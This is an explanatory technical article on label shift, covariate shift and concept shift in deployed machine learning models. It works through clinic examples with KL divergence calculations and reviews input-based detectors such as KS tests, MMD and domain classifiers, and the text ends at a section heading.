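# Label shift, covariate shift and the detectors that can catch each

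## Label shift, covariate shift and what a detector tests

Dataset shift, or distribution shift, is a difference between the data used to build and validate a machine learning model and the data the model receives in use. A model's measured accuracy holds only for data like the data used to measure it, so a shift can make the model worse without any visible failure. In label shift the mix of outcomes changes, while in covariate shift the mix of inputs does. A shift detector is a statistical procedure that compares new data with old and raises an alarm when they differ by more than chance would explain. The shifts it can detect depend on what it compares.

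Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, introduce the problem with an imagined clinic. In August the clinic trains a model to predict pneumonia from chest X-rays, using the previous year's images and the physicians' diagnoses. About 0.1% of the patients in the training data have pneumonia, and for several months the model flags about 0.1% of new patients. In January it flags 5%. The model has not changed, so the new X-rays must differ from the old ones. There may be an outbreak, with many more pneumonia patients whose X-rays look like those of earlier pneumonia patients. Or the clinic may have bought a new scanner or begun to serve an older population, and the model now reacts to kinds of images that were rare in its training data.

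Something close to this happened in 2020. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) counted the alerts from a widely used model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The share of patients who set off an alert each day rose from 9% to 21% between three weeks before the first COVID-19 case and three weeks after it. The University of Michigan paused the alerts after nurses complained of too many. Hospitals had cancelled elective surgery by then, which left sicker patients in the beds and could explain the higher share. Wong and colleagues did not measure the model's accuracy, so we can't tell from their counts whether it had got worse.

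### Two ways to factor one distribution

Write x for an input (an X-ray, an email, a row in a table) and y for its label, the thing that the model is to predict. The source distribution, p, describes the inputs and labels on which people built and validated the model. The target distribution, q, describes those that it meets in use. Each is a joint distribution over pairs of x and y, and a joint distribution splits into factors in two ways:

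p(x, y) = p(x) p(y|x) = p(y) p(x|y)

The joint distribution of inputs x and labels y can always be written as either p(x) p(y|x) or p(y) p(x|y). In the first form, an input is drawn, then a label with a probability that depends on the input. In the second, the label comes first. For example, a patient has or does not have pneumonia, and then produces an X-ray typical of sick or healthy patients. Covariate shift assumes that p(y|x) stays fixed when the joint distribution changes, while label shift assumes that p(x|y) does.

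Label shift changes how often each class occurs but not the distribution of inputs within each class. Formally, q(y) differs from p(y) while q(x|y) equals p(x|y), so q(x, y) = q(y) p(x|y). The pneumonia outbreak is one example. Raschka (2024), in *Machine Learning Q and AI*, gives the more everyday example of a spam filter trained on emails that were half spam and then used where only 10% of emails are spam.

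Under covariate shift, the input distribution changes from p(x) to q(x), but the distribution of labels given an input stays the same. So q(y|x) = p(y|x), and q(x, y) = q(x) p(y|x). The spam filter would face covariate shift if customers began to receive much longer emails from another time zone, but an email with given features remained as likely to be spam as before.

Concept shift is a change in p(y|x), so that the same input calls for a different label. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of an online textbook, gives as examples the names of soft drinks, which vary by region in the United States, and the diagnostic criteria for mental illness, which change over time. Concept shift is "pure" when p(x) does not change.

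Label shift also changes p(y|x). Lipton and colleagues point out that a cough becomes stronger evidence of pneumonia during an epidemic, even though the symptoms of pneumonia are the same as before. The change in p(y|x) results from the new class mix, and Bayes' rule gives its size from the old and new class frequencies. The term "concept shift" is best kept for changes that the class mix cannot explain.

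*A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* (Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues, 2012) illustrates label shift, covariate shift and concept shift with a single numerical input. In the label shift example, class 1 clusters around 2 and class 0 around −2, and the clusters stay in place while the share of class 1 rises from 50% to 70%. In the covariate shift example, the clusters of inputs move from −2 and 2 to −1 and 1, while the curve giving the probability of class 1 at each point stays the same. In the concept shift example, the inputs stay the same and the curve changes. Both factors can also change at once. In 2012, Moreno-Torres and colleagues considered such mixed cases impossible to solve.

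| Shift | What changes | What stays fixed | Other names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label shift | class frequencies | the inputs within each class | prior probability shift, target shift, prevalence shift |
| Covariate shift | frequencies of inputs | the label probabilities for each input | population drift |
| Concept shift | the label probabilities for each input | frequencies of inputs, if the shift is pure | concept drift, functional relation change, class definition change |

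### Two traps in the vocabulary

Some authors call any change in p(x) covariate shift. Under this usage, label shift normally counts as a kind of covariate shift rather than an alternative to it, because a new class mix normally brings a new mix of inputs. Moreno-Torres and colleagues collected definitions of covariate shift from the literature. The original one, from 2000, mentions only a difference in the density of x, and another requires p(y|x) to change, which is the reverse of the usual condition. Raschka defines covariate shift strictly, with p(y|x) fixed, but later writes that label shift and concept shift "usually also imply covariate shift". For concept shift, this can be true only if covariate shift now means any change in p(x). *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) calls such a change feature drift, which is a more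 neutral name.

The other trap is that some sources mistakenly say label shift preserves p(y|x), when it preserves p(x|y). The preprint of *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2024) has this slip, but the published version has the right formula. Raschka's chapter has the same slip, which is easy to miss because he calls p(y|x) the "class-conditional distribution", the usual name for p(x|y).

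The misprint matters because it turns the definition of label shift into a definition of covariate shift. The class frequencies p(y) are the average of p(y|x) over all inputs, so if p(y|x) stays fixed, p(y) can change only when p(x) changes. A change in p(x) with p(y|x) fixed is covariate shift.

### What a detector does

A detector needs a reference sample from the source and a batch from the target. In the setup Leest and colleagues describe, the reference sample is held-out test data or data from an earlier period when the model performed acceptably, and the batches are successive days or weeks of production data. Cobb and Van Looveren (2022), in *Towards Practicable Sequential Shift Detectors*, add that a detector that uses the model itself should not take its reference sample from the model's training data. A model tends to be more confident on examples it has already fitted, and the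 detector could flag the difference as a shift.

The detector then runs a hypothesis test whose null hypothesis is that whatever it compares has not changed, for instance that q(x) equals p(x). It computes a test statistic from the two samples, which grows as the samples differ more. The p-value is the probability of a statistic at least that large if the null hypothesis is true.

A permutation test is a common way to get a p-value, and *A Unified Framework for Dataset Shift Diagnostics* (Polo, Izbicki and colleagues, 2023) uses it for several kinds of shift. The test pools the two samples. Then, B times, it shuffles the tags that mark each example as source or target and recomputes the statistic. Shuffled tags carry no information, so the B values show what chance alone produces. If k of them are at least as large as the real statistic, the p-value is (1 + k)/(B + 1). With 999 shuffles and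 k = 12, that is 0.013. The detector raises an alarm if the p-value is below a threshold α that its operator chose beforehand, often 0.05.

The false-alarm rate, or Type I error rate, is how often a detector fires when nothing has changed, and a valid test keeps it at or below α. Power is how often the detector fires when something has changed. Suppose the clinic's model used to flag exactly 0.1% of patients, and a detector counts the flags in each batch of 1,000. At the old rate, about 8% of batches would contain three or more flags and about 2% would contain four or more, so with α = 0.05 the detector can fire only at four or more. If the rate jumps to 5%, a batch will contain about fifty flags and the detector will almost always fire. If the rate only doubles to 0.2%, the detector will fire on about 14% of batches. With batches of 10,000, the threshold is 16 flags and power against the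 same doubling rises to about 84%. When a detector doesn't fire, that is weak evidence that nothing has changed, unless its operator knows its power against the shifts that matter.

Many detectors run several tests at once, one for each feature or each class. Ten independent tests at α = 0.05 give at least one false alarm 40% of the time. The Bonferroni correction divides α by the number of tests, here to 0.005, which keeps the overall false-alarm rate at or below 5% whether or not the tests are independent. Roschewitz and colleagues, for example, run one test for each class their model can predict and another on image features, and correct for all of them together. Singh (2026) stresses in *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* that the correction reduces power. If the clinic's test on 10,000 patients were one of ten, its alarm would start at 20 flags instead of 16, and its power against a doubling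 would fall from 84% to about 53%.

A detector that tests a fresh batch every day at α = 0.05 gives a false alarm about once in twenty days. Cobb and Van Looveren consider overlapping batches, where a window gains one new example and drops one old one at each step, so consecutive tests use almost the same data. With a threshold made for a single test, such detectors gave false alarms orders of magnitude less often than the nominal rate, and so had less power than they could have had. Cobb and Van Looveren also describe alarms that are correct but useless. A batch of animal photographs taken at night always differs from a reference set that also contains daytime pictures, so a strict test of equality would fire every night.

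### Late labels and the choice of remedy

With fresh labels, an operator could check whether the model is still accurate. Fresh labels are rare, because there is little need to predict outcomes that are already known. Leest and colleagues describe the usual cases, in which a bank may confirm a fraud only after an investigation, a customer's report or a chargeback, and a lender learns of a default months after granting the loan. In *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* (2025), Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues judged timely outcomes so hard to obtain in hospitals that they used a detector that needs no labels to monitor a model of patient deaths at seven Toronto hospitals. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) states that purely label-free monitoring of a model's errors can guarantee its false-alarm rate only under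 assumptions about the model's calibration, meaning how well its predicted probabilities match real frequencies. Because labels are rare, most detectors use only x or the model's predictions from x, and a pure concept shift leaves both unchanged.

The right response to an alarm depends on the kind of shift. Under label shift, the ratio of new to old class frequencies, q(y)/p(y), is enough for a correction. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) says an operator can use the ratio to update the predicted probabilities directly, or to weight the training examples and retrain. Updating a prediction means multiplying each class's probability by that class's ratio, then rescaling so the probabilities sum to 1. Suppose the true rate of pneumonia among the clinic's patients has risen from 0.1% to 5%. The ratio is 50 for pneumonia and about 0.95 for its absence. If the old model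 was well calibrated, an X-ray to which it gives a 10% chance of pneumonia should now get about 85%. This is why Lipton and colleagues suspect that the true rate in January is even higher than the 5% the model flags.

Under covariate shift, the correct probability for the same X-ray is still 10%, because p(y|x) has not changed, and the "corrected" 85% would be badly wrong. Roschewitz and colleagues warn that in medical imaging, recalibrating for a change in prevalence can ruin a model's calibration if the real cause of the shift is a new scanner. The standard remedy for covariate shift is importance weighting, which means retraining with each training example weighted by q(x)/p(x). *Distribution Shift in Missing Data Imputation* (2026) explains that the weights give an unbiased estimate of the model's error on the target. However, they can be huge for inputs that are common in the target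 and rare in the source, and *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026) notes that the method can be unstable in finite samples for this reason. Neither correction works under concept shift, because the old labels are no longer right for the target and the model needs new ones.

Leest and colleagues measured how far off a performance estimate can be when the shift is wrongly identified, using a model that predicts which customers will leave a music streaming service. They applied importance weighting to old labelled data to estimate the model's current F1 score, which combines missed cases and false positives into one number between 0 and 1. When they made less active users more common, the estimate was off by 0.01 on average. When they simulated a failed join between database tables, which set the recorded activity of half the users to zero, it was off by 0.16. An estimate that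 assumed no change would have been off by only 0.09. Recorded activity falls in both cases, so a detector that compares inputs can fire in both. But after the failed join, a zero no longer reliably indicates an inactive user, and the remedy is to repair the join.

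## What each shift changes in the inputs, labels and predictions

A simple example can illustrate both shifts. At a clinic, 10% of patients are ill. A finding appears on the scans of 80% of ill patients and 10% of healthy ones. The clinic has two scanners, A and B, and 40% of patients go through scanner B, regardless of whether they are ill or have the finding. An input x has two parts, the finding (present or absent) and the scanner (A or B), and the label y is "ill" or "healthy". The model ignores the scanner and predicts "ill" whenever the finding is present.

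In the source data, the model flags 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 17% of patients. Out of every 100 patients, 8 are ill and flagged, 9 are healthy and flagged, 2 are ill and not flagged, and 81 are healthy and not flagged. So a flagged patient has a 47% chance of being ill (8 in 17), an unflagged patient has a 2.4% chance (2 in 83), and the model classifies 89% of patients correctly.

### Label shift moves the inputs too

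Suppose an outbreak raises the share of ill patients to 30%, while ill patients and healthy patients each look the same as before. The inputs are a mixture of the two groups, with the class frequencies as weights:

q(x) = Σ_y q(y) p(x|y)

Label shift changes the weights, and the mixture changes with them. The finding now appears in 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 31% of patients. The share of scanner B stays at 40%, because both groups use it equally. With only two classes, the change in the inputs is a simple product:

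q(x) − p(x) = [q(ill) − p(ill)] × [p(x|ill) − p(x|healthy)]

The share of patients with the finding rises by 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14, from 17% to 31%. A label shift between two classes therefore changes the input distribution unless both classes have the same one. With three or more classes, the changes can cancel. Suppose the clinic also had a third group of patients, 45% of whom show the finding. It could replace one ill and one healthy patient with two from that group, which would change the class mix but not the input distribution, because the expected number of findings would stay at 0.9.

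The predictions change in the same way as the inputs. A prediction ŷ depends on the label only through x, so p(ŷ|y) stays fixed when p(x|y) does, as Lipton and colleagues prove. The model still flags 80% of the ill and 10% of the healthy, so it now flags 31% of everyone. The share of people flagged has risen by 14 percentage points and the share who are ill by 20, so the rise in flags understates the outbreak.

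By Bayes' rule, q(y|x) = q(y) p(x|y) / q(x), so the outbreak raises the chance that a flagged patient is ill from 47% to 77% (24 in 31), and the chance that an unflagged patient is ill from 2.4% to 8.7% (6 in 69). The model's accuracy drops a little, from 89% to 87%, because the extra missed patients outnumber the false positives that the outbreak removes.

### Covariate shift may leave the labels alone

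Now suppose there is no outbreak, but the clinic sends 80% of its patients through scanner B instead of 40%. The scanner carries no information about illness, so p(y|x) is the same as before and this is a covariate shift. The new label frequencies come from averaging the old label probabilities over the new inputs:

q(y) = Σ_x q(x) p(y|x)

Here the average is still 10%. The model still flags 17% of patients and is right about 89% of them. A detector that compares scanner types could catch this shift because the mix of scanners has changed a lot, but one that compares predictions would miss it because the predictions show no change.

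Other covariate shifts do change how often each label occurs. Suppose local doctors start to refer more people whose earlier scan showed the finding, so that its frequency doubles to 34%. The doctors select on the finding alone, so the illness rate is still 47% among patients with the finding and 2.4% among those without it. The share of ill patients rises to 0.34 × 0.47 + 0.66 × 0.024, or 17.6%, and the model flags 34% of patients. González, Moreo and Sebastiani (2023), in *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift*, distinguish variants of covariate shift, mostly by what happens to the class frequencies, and consider these variants understudied.

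Covariate shift generally changes what each class looks like. Rearranging Bayes' rule gives

q(x|y) = p(x|y) × [q(x)/p(x)] / [q(y)/p(y)]

A covariate shift must change the class frequencies, the within-class distributions or both, because together they determine p(x). The change of scanners raises the share of ill patients with scans from scanner B from 40% to 80%. The change in referrals raises the share of patients with the finding from 80% to 91% among the ill and from 10% to 22% among the healthy.

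Under covariate shift, p(y|x) stays fixed, but the meaning of a prediction, p(y|ŷ), can change. Tasche (2022), in *Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift*, gives an example with one numerical input. In the source, one class centres on 0 and the other on 1.5; in the target, the inputs centre on 2.5. If a model predicts the higher class above some threshold, its positive cases lie further above that threshold in the target, so a larger share of them belong to that class. Tasche varied the threshold, and assuming that p(y|ŷ) was unchanged gave the wrong class frequencies every time. A prediction's meaning is guaranteed to stay fixed under every covariate shift only if the prediction preserves everything in x that bears on y. The clinic's model meets this condition because it discards only the scanner. Under label shift, p(ŷ|y) stays fixed whatever the model discards.

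### When both assumptions hold at once

*Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (Tasche, 2023) describes both shifts by the ratio of the new joint distribution to the old one, q(x, y)/p(x, y). This ratio equals q(x)/p(x) under covariate shift and q(y)/p(y) under label shift. If the assumptions of both shifts hold, the two expressions must be equal for every pair of x and y that can occur.

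That is a severe restriction, because classes that share inputs must grow or shrink by the same factor. Patients with the finding can be ill or healthy, so q(ill)/p(ill) and q(healthy)/p(healthy) would both have to equal the ratio for the finding. Since the class frequencies sum to 1 before and after, two equal ratios would both have to be 1, which means no shift at all.

The exception is a problem in which the input determines the label. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) describes this as a degenerate case in which the label shift and covariate shift assumptions can both hold. If every ill patient had the finding and no healthy patient did, an outbreak would leave p(y|x) unchanged at 0 or 1, so it would be both a label shift and a covariate shift. Not every covariate shift in that clinic would be a label shift, however. Moving patients to scanner B would change the inputs within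 each class, so it would be only a covariate shift.

### Measuring how far each part moves

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence puts the movements of inputs and labels on one scale. For any quantity z with source distribution p and target distribution q, it is

KL(Z) = Σ_z q(z) ln[q(z)/p(z)]

With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. The logarithm measures how strongly a single observation favours q over p, so the divergence is the average evidence for q over p from one target example. It is never negative, because ln t ≤ t − 1 for every positive t, and setting t = p(z)/q(z) and averaging over q gives −KL(Z) ≤ Σ p(z) − 1 ≤ 0. The divergence is zero only when q and p are equal.

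Write KL(X), KL(Y) and KL(X,Y) for the divergences of the inputs, the labels and the pairs. For a conditional distribution, take the divergence at each value of the condition and average over the target. So KL(Y|X) is the average, over target inputs, of the divergence between q(y|x) and p(y|x), and KL(X|Y) is the average, over target labels, of the divergence between q(x|y) and p(x|y). Then

KL(X,Y) = KL(X) + KL(Y|X) = KL(Y) + KL(X|Y)

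The proof takes the two factorizations of the joint distribution and a logarithm. Since q(x, y) = q(x) q(y|x), and likewise for p,

ln[q(x, y)/p(x, y)] = ln[q(x)/p(x)] + ln[q(y|x)/p(y|x)]

Averaging both sides over the target distribution turns the left side into KL(X,Y). The term ln[q(x)/p(x)] does not involve y, so its average is KL(X). Averaging the remaining term over y with x held fixed gives the divergence between q(y|x) and p(y|x), and averaging that divergence over x gives KL(Y|X). The other half of the identity follows in the same way from q(y) q(x|y). Polo and colleagues build their DetectShift tests on this identity and estimate the conditional terms by subtraction.

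Label shift means KL(X|Y) = 0, which leaves KL(Y) = KL(X) + KL(Y|X). No term is negative, so KL(X) ≤ KL(Y), and the input distribution never changes more than the label distribution. Covariate shift means KL(Y|X) = 0, which leaves KL(X) = KL(Y) + KL(X|Y), so the label distribution never changes more than the input distribution.

The clinic's figures, in nats and rounded, are as follows.

| Change | Inputs | Labels, given the input | Labels | Inputs, given the label | Inputs and labels together |
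|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outbreak, 10% to 30% ill | 0.059 | 0.095 | 0.154 | 0 | 0.154 |
| Scanner B, 40% to 80% | 0.335 | 0 | 0 | 0.335 | 0.335 |
| Referrals, finding 17% to 34% | 0.084 | 0 | 0.027 | 0.058 | 0.084 |

For the outbreak, KL(Y) = 0.3 ln(0.3/0.1) + 0.7 ln(0.7/0.9) = 0.154, and KL(X) = 0.31 ln(0.31/0.17) + 0.69 ln(0.69/0.83) = 0.059. The scanner adds nothing to KL(X) because its frequencies are the same for both groups and do not change. For the scanner change, KL(X) = 0.8 ln(0.8/0.4) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.6) = 0.335.

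These numbers roughly indicate how many examples a detector needs. Someone who knew both distributions exactly could add up the evidence from each example until the data were 1,000 times as likely under the target as under the source. Based on the average evidence per example, that would take about 45 labels or 118 unlabelled scans for the outbreak, and about 21 scans for the change of scanners, which harms nobody. Real detectors need more because they have to learn the distributions from samples.

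Under label shift, the inputs and labels move equally far only if KL(Y|X) is also zero, meaning both assumptions hold. *A Semiparametric Efficient Approach To Label Shift Estimation and Quantification* (2022) proves a matching result about Fisher information, which measures how precisely data let us estimate an unknown quantity. Inputs carry as much information about the class frequencies as labels do if and only if no two classes share any inputs. In the clinic, when the illness rate is near its original 10%, a scan carries about 31% as much information about that rate as a label does, so about three scans give as much information as one label.

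The identity also applies to predictions. A prediction is a function of x, so KL(X) = KL(Ŷ) + KL(X|Ŷ), and the predictions can never shift more than the inputs. In the outbreak, the predictions shift by the full 0.059 nats because the model uses the one feature that changed. When the scanners change, the inputs shift by 0.335 nats but the predictions don't shift at all. An output-based detector can therefore never have more evidence than an ideal input-based one, although a practical test may find the evidence more easily in one column of predictions than in thousands of pixels.

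### What the accounting leaves open

The names of the terms can mislead. In *An Information-theoretic Approach to Distribution Shifts*, Federici, Tomioka and Forré (2021) use a closely related identity. They pool the two datasets and measure how much x and y reveal about which dataset an example came from. They call the part that x reveals covariate shift, and the part that y adds once x is known concept shift. By these definitions, the outbreak involves both covariate shift and concept shift, even though ill and healthy patients each look just as they did before. If the same data are factored by label first, the whole outbreak appears as a change in the labels.

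Shifts can also combine. If the outbreak and the change of scanners happen together, KL(X,Y) is 0.488 nats, and neither p(y|x) nor p(x|y) stays fixed. Tasche (2026), in *Factorizable Joint Shift Revisited*, studies shifts whose joint ratio is a function of x times a function of y, and shows that each is equivalent to a label shift followed by a covariate shift, or the reverse. The two inequalities need not hold for such a mixture. Here the input distribution changes by 0.394 nats and the label distribution by 0.154, so the comparison looks like covariate shift even though a third of the patients are now ill.

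The KL divergence is finite only if the source could have produced everything that occurs in the target. A new scanner C, absent from the source data, would make KL(X) infinite. The kind of shift would also be undefined, because the source has no p(y|x) for scans from that machine. Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, show that the usual measure of concept shift can take arbitrary values in such cases. Oda (2026), in *Separating Covariate Shift from Mechanism Change with Two Discriminators*, uses the pooled form of the identity, where the total can't exceed ln 2, or 0.693 nats, when the datasets are the same size. This measure stays finite for scanner C, but when the inputs change a lot, a change in p(y|x) can add little to the total. If scanner C replaced both old machines, the input term would equal the full 0.693, and the remainder would be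 zero whatever p(y|x) was for the new scans.

### Is covariate shift the only one visible without labels?

In *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift*, Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan (2022) introduce the Detectron, a detector that trains new classifiers to disagree with the deployed one. They use the strict definition of covariate shift and write that without true labels "covariate shift is the only type of distribution shift that can be identified".

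The claim holds only under the looser usage, in which any change in p(x) counts as covariate shift. Under the stricter definition, it fails whether "identified" means "noticed" or "recognized as covariate shift". The outbreak refutes the first reading. It changes p(y|x), so it is not a covariate shift in their sense, yet it raises both the finding and the flags from 17% to 31%, and anyone can count these without diagnoses. The second reading fails because unlabelled data show only q(x) and, as Tasche points out, cannot separate two joint distributions with the same q(x).

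*Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (2025) states that a detector without labels can detect a change in p(x) alone or a change in both p(x) and p(y|x). Label shift usually changes both. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) likewise treats changes in p(x) and p(y|x) as categories that can overlap. Even when a detector without labels catches a change in both, it measures only the change in the inputs. In the outbreak, that change accounts for 0.059 of the 0.154 nats, and the detector cannot measure the other 0.095.

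### Why pure concept shift is invisible

Suppose the clinic adopts a stricter diagnostic guideline. Of the patients with the finding, 20% now count as ill instead of 47%, while the illness rate among patients without it stays the same. The true illness rate drops from 10% to 5.4%, and the model's accuracy falls from 89% to 84.4%. The same people still come in and go through the same scanners, so the finding still appears in 17% of patients and the model still flags 17%.

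No statistic computed from unlabelled inputs can detect a shift better than chance if the shift leaves the input distribution unchanged. Let T be any statistic of this kind, for example a distance between samples, the model's average confidence or the disagreement among several models. T may also use the old labels and the model's weights, because the guideline changes neither. If q(x) = p(x), a batch from the target has the same distribution as a batch from the source, so T has the same distribution on both. The detector therefore fires equally often with and without the shift, which means its power equals its false-alarm rate.

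The argument extends to shifts that are nearly pure. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event. An alarm is an event, so a detector's power can exceed its false-alarm rate by at most the total variation distance between the distributions of whole input batches before and after the shift. *Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector* (2026) proves a theorem of this form for models that rank stocks, showing that no way of aggregating scores computed from the inputs can detect strict concept shift better than chance.

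Experiments confirm that monitors without labels miss changes that affect only the relation between inputs and labels. In *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems*, Solozobov (2026) tested four such monitors on 1.37 million consumer loans, tracking features, predicted scores, confidence and the entropy of the predictions. When Solozobov altered the features, the feature monitor's index rose by up to 1.84, where a common industry alarm level is 0.2. When he altered only the relation between features and defaults, every monitor changed by exactly zero in every period. He rightly presents this as a check on the structure of the monitors, since none of them reads the labels. Oda swapped two easily confused classes in a region holding 22% of a dataset of forest types. The input monitors again detected nothing, while a comparison that included labels detected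 the swap at nine standard deviations.

An alarm can still go off during a concept shift if the inputs also happen to change. If the clinic moved patients to scanner B in the week of the new guideline, an input-based detector could fire, but it would have fired under the old guideline too.

| Shift | Inputs | Predictions | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label shift (outbreak) | Move, unless changes among several classes cancel; finding 17% to 31% | Move if the model's predictions reflect the change in the inputs; flags 17% to 31% | Always move; ill 10% to 30% |
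| Covariate shift in a feature unrelated to the label and ignored by the model (scanner) | Always move; scanner B 40% to 80% | Do not move; flags 17% | Do not move; ill 10% |
| Covariate shift in a feature that bears on the label and that the model uses (referrals) | Always move; finding 17% to 34% | Usually move; flags 17% to 34% | Usually move; ill 10% to 17.6% |
| Pure concept shift (guideline) | Never move; finding 17% | Never move; flags 17% | May move; ill 10% to 5.4% |

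## Detectors that compare inputs

An input-based detector compares a batch of new inputs with the reference sample, without using the deployed model's predictions. *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model* (2026) sorts shift detectors into statistical tests, distances between samples and trained classifiers. The usual examples are the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) and the domain classifier. All three can run on raw inputs or on features, which are a shorter list of numbers computed from each input.

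### A separate test for each feature

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) test handles one numerical feature at a time. For any value z, let F_p(z) be the share of reference examples at or below z, and F_q(z) the same share in the new batch. The test statistic is the largest gap between the two:

D = max_z |F_p(z) − F_q(z)|

If nothing has changed, D varies by chance in the same way for every continuous feature, so the p-value comes from a standard formula and needs no shuffling. With K features, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, run K tests and raise an alarm if the smallest p-value is below α/K, which is the Bonferroni correction. For two large samples of n examples each, this means that some feature must show a gap of

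D > √(ln(2K/α)/n)

With n = 1,000 and α = 0.05, the gap must reach 6.1 percentage points for a single feature, 8.5 for 32 features, and 10.2 for 784, the number of pixels in a small image of a handwritten digit. The correction raises the required gap less than dividing α by 784 might suggest, because the gap depends on the number of features, K, only through a logarithm. Halving the gap that the test can detect takes four times as many examples.

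The KS test takes little compute because it sorts the values of each feature and needs no training. It also shows which feature's distribution changed. Categorical features, such as the type of scanner, need a chi-squared test on the counts instead.

However, testing each feature separately misses changes in how features go together. Suppose a software fault joins the left half of one patient's X-ray to the right half of another's. Every image is now wrong, but the brightness of each half and of each pixel has the same distribution as before, so separate tests would miss the fault no matter how many examples they used.

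### Maximum mean discrepancy

The MMD compares whole inputs. It needs a kernel k(a, b), a function that measures how similar two inputs are. A common choice is the Gaussian kernel, exp(−‖a − b‖²/γ²), which is 1 for identical inputs and falls towards 0 as they move apart. Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues (2012), in *A Kernel Two-Sample Test*, give this estimate for n source inputs x and m target inputs x′:

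MMD² = 1/(n(n−1)) Σ_{i≠j} k(x_i, x_j) + 1/(m(m−1)) Σ_{i≠j} k(x′_i, x′_j) − 2/(nm) Σ_{i,j} k(x_i, x′_j)

The formula adds the average similarity within the source to the average similarity within the target, then subtracts twice the average similarity between them. If both samples come from one distribution, the three averages differ only by noise, so the result is close to zero.

For the clinic from the previous section, suppose the kernel is 1 when two patients have the same finding and the same scanner, and 0 otherwise. Two patients from before the outbreak match with probability 0.3733, two from during the outbreak with probability 0.2975, and one from each period with probability 0.3252. So the squared MMD is 0.3733 + 0.2975 − 2 × 0.3252 = 0.0204.

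With a Gaussian kernel, the true MMD is zero only if the two distributions are identical, so with enough data it would detect the mismatched X-ray halves. Other kernels can miss some differences. A degree-two polynomial kernel, for example, cannot distinguish two distributions with the same mean and variance.

A test may need a lot of data to detect a difference. Gretton and colleagues prove that no test has guaranteed power at a fixed sample size. For example, q could pick at random from a finite list of m² examples drawn from p. More than 60% of the time, a batch of m examples from q would contain no repeats, and it would then be an ordinary sample from p.

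The p-value usually comes from the permutation test described earlier, which *Computational-Statistical Trade-off in Kernel Two-Sample Testing with Random Fourier Features* (2024) recommends because it controls the false-alarm rate at any sample size. *Kernel Two-Sample Tests for Manifold Data* (2021) explains that the test computes the similarity of every pair only once, and each shuffle averages the same numbers in new groups. The time and memory needed still grow with the square of the sample size. Two samples of 1,000 give 4 million similarities, while two samples of 10,000 give 400 million, which take up 3.2 gigabytes at 8 bytes each. Rabanser and colleagues stopped at 1,000 target examples for this reason. Shekhar, Kim and Ramdas (2022), in *A Permutation-free Kernel Two-Sample Test*, avoid shuffling by splitting the sample and rescaling the statistic, which slightly reduces power.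 At small sample sizes, the hardware can matter more than the formula. Almansour and Tonguz (2026), in *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*, timed open-source tools on batches of 16 aerial photographs and found that MMD on a graphics processor was faster than KS tests on an ordinary processor.

A bigger problem is the number of dimensions. In *On the Decreasing Power of Kernel and Distance based Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests*, Reddi, Ramdas and colleagues (2014) took two normal distributions whose means differ by one standard deviation in one coordinate, then added coordinates that contain only noise. The KL divergence stays at 0.5 nats, so the problem gets no harder in principle, but the power of the MMD test fell for every kernel width they tried. The added noise makes the difference between the distributions small relative to the distances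 between points. With one coordinate, the average squared distance is 2 between two points from the same distribution and 3 between points from different ones. With 1,000 coordinates, the averages are 2,000 and 2,001. Reddi and colleagues attribute the belief that MMD copes well with high dimensions partly to simulations that shifted every coordinate, so the total difference grew with the number of coordinates.

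### Training a classifier to tell old from new

A domain classifier learns which differences to look for. In *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016) pool equal numbers of source and target inputs, label each with its origin, and split the pool at random into a training set and a held-out set. They train a classifier to predict the labels and count its correct predictions on the held-out set. If the two distributions are the same, the classifier can do no better than chance, and the count follows a binomial distribution with success probability 1/2. With 500 held-out examples and α = 0.05, the test detects a shift when at least 269 predictions (53.8%) are correct.

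If the classifier's true accuracy is ½ + ε and there are n held-out examples, the power is about

Φ((ε√n − z/2)/√(¼ − ε²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and z is 1.645 for α = 0.05. The best possible accuracy is ½ + ½TV, where TV is the total variation distance between the two input distributions. In the outbreak TV is 0.14, so even a perfect domain classifier is right only 57% of the time, and needs about 310 held-out examples to raise the alarm four times in five.

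The classifier also needs training examples, which cannot be reused in the test. Lopez-Paz and Oquab note that a flexible classifier finds subtler differences but needs more training data, which leaves less for the test. *Two-sample test based on Self-Organizing Maps* (2022) describes the method as unsuitable for small datasets for this reason, and adds that counting right and wrong answers wastes information. Koch, Baumgartner and Berens (2024), in *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms*, avoid the second problem by comparing the classifier's average scores on the two samples. On retinal photographs, 500 training images were enough to reliably detect a shift towards lower-quality images, but detecting a shift to women only, which human experts cannot recognize in such images, took 30,000.

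Training the classifier requires knowing which sample each image came from, but not the diagnoses. An investigator can also see what has changed by looking at the images that the classifier assigns most confidently to the target. But the classifier must be retrained for every batch, which Roschewitz and colleagues call highly impractical for continuous monitoring. MMD with a learned kernel, which Koch and colleagues also tried, has the same drawback.

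### The features decide what a detector can catch

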